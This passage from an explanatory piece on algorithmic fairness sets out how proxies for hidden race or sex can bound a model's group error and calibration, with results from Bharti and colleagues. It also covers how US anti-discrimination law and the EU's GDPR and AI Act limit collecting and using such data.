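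E[ẑ · 1{h(x) ≠ y}] / E[ẑ] ≈ E[z · 1{h(x) ≠ y}] / E[z]

for every model h that the later user might choose. The right-hand side is the model's true error rate in the group. In the example, guesses of 0.45 for the 100 misclassified people add up to 45, and if all the guesses add up to 300, the proxy gives the correct 15%. This is multiaccuracy applied to the proxy, with the people each model gets wrong as the groups. It can hold even when nobody can tell which applicants are Black.

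If the proxy's rates are within α of the true ones, a model with equal error rates according to the proxy has true error rates within 2α of each other. The person training the proxy must know roughly which prediction tasks will come later, since the mistakes depend on the task. Diana and colleagues also prove that the true probability of belonging to the group, given the other features, is a perfect proxy, but only if race adds no information about the outcome once those features are known. That condition seems to fail for the health score with incomplete family histories.

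Bharti and colleagues deal with calibration directly. They assume a yes-or-no proxy for each group and a known share e of people whom it misclassifies. For the size-weighted calibration error they prove that

error in the true group ≤ error in the proxy group + min(e, √(e · MSE)),

where MSE is the model's average squared error. The reason is simple. Replacing the true group with the proxy group affects only the misclassified people, and each of them can change the average by at most their own prediction error, which is never more than 1. If a proxy misclassifies 2% of people and the model's error in the proxy group is 0.03, its error in the true group is at most 0.05.

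A hospital can lower this bound by multicalibrating its model for the proxy groups. Bharti and colleagues tried it on decision trees for three tasks while hiding race, sex or both:

| Task | Hidden attribute | Bound before correction | Bound after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, California | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance, California | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

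The bounds for two better models on the X-ray task, a logistic regression and a neural network, started at 0.11 and 0.12, and correction added almost nothing.

These bounds are weaker than they look, because they are weighted by group size. A bound of 0.13 rules out nothing for a group that makes up 13% of the population or less. The proxies' low error rates can also be misleading when a group is small. In the income task, the proxy for Black women misclassified 2.7% of people, but a proxy that never labelled anyone a Black woman would do about as well, because Black women are only about 3% of California's population. The method also needs the proxy's error rate in the population where the hospital uses the model, and a rate measured elsewhere may be wrong.

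Bharti and colleagues warn that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and say that organizations should use them only to assess and promote fairness. In the insurance task, the model could often infer sex from a record of whether someone had given birth in the past year, which shows that a dataset can reveal a sensitive attribute even after its owner deletes that column.

### What the law allows

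The law can require an organization to look for discrimination and also limit how it responds. Diana and colleagues cite US consumer lending as an area where a model may not use race as an input. For hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that corrected a hiring test separately for men and women would probably violate this rule, even if the correction made the scores more accurate for both. So would one that used different cutoffs to equalize error rates. Yet New York City, as Ragnedda and Ruiu note, requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools. An employer there may need data on race and sex to test its scores but be unable to use those data to correct them.

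The researchers who introduced multicalibration see an advantage in it here, since its groups can be defined by any recorded feature and need not single out a protected trait for special treatment. An organization could correct its scores for many groups defined by ordinary features, and use data on race only to check the result. This would work for the redlining lender, which had ignored income, but not fully for the health score, because race carried information that the other features lacked.

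The two proxy methods may also differ legally. A lender using Diana and colleagues' approach needs the proxy only while training its model. Under the correction that Bharti and colleagues tested, the model adjusts a person's score at the time of the decision, based on their predicted group. A court might well view that as equivalent to using race, and it might object to the first method too.

European law focuses more on who may hold the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of especially sensitive data, a category that includes ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access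 to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, by August 2026 a political agreement had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems while work on standards and guidance continued.

A firm that relies on the 2024 exception might therefore have to explain why proxies would not be enough. It would have a good reason in the case of small groups, because the proxy bounds guarantee them almost nothing. Using proxies would not necessarily exempt the firm from the rules on sensitive data either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive trait, and the purpose of a proxy for ethnic origin is to reveal that trait indirectly.
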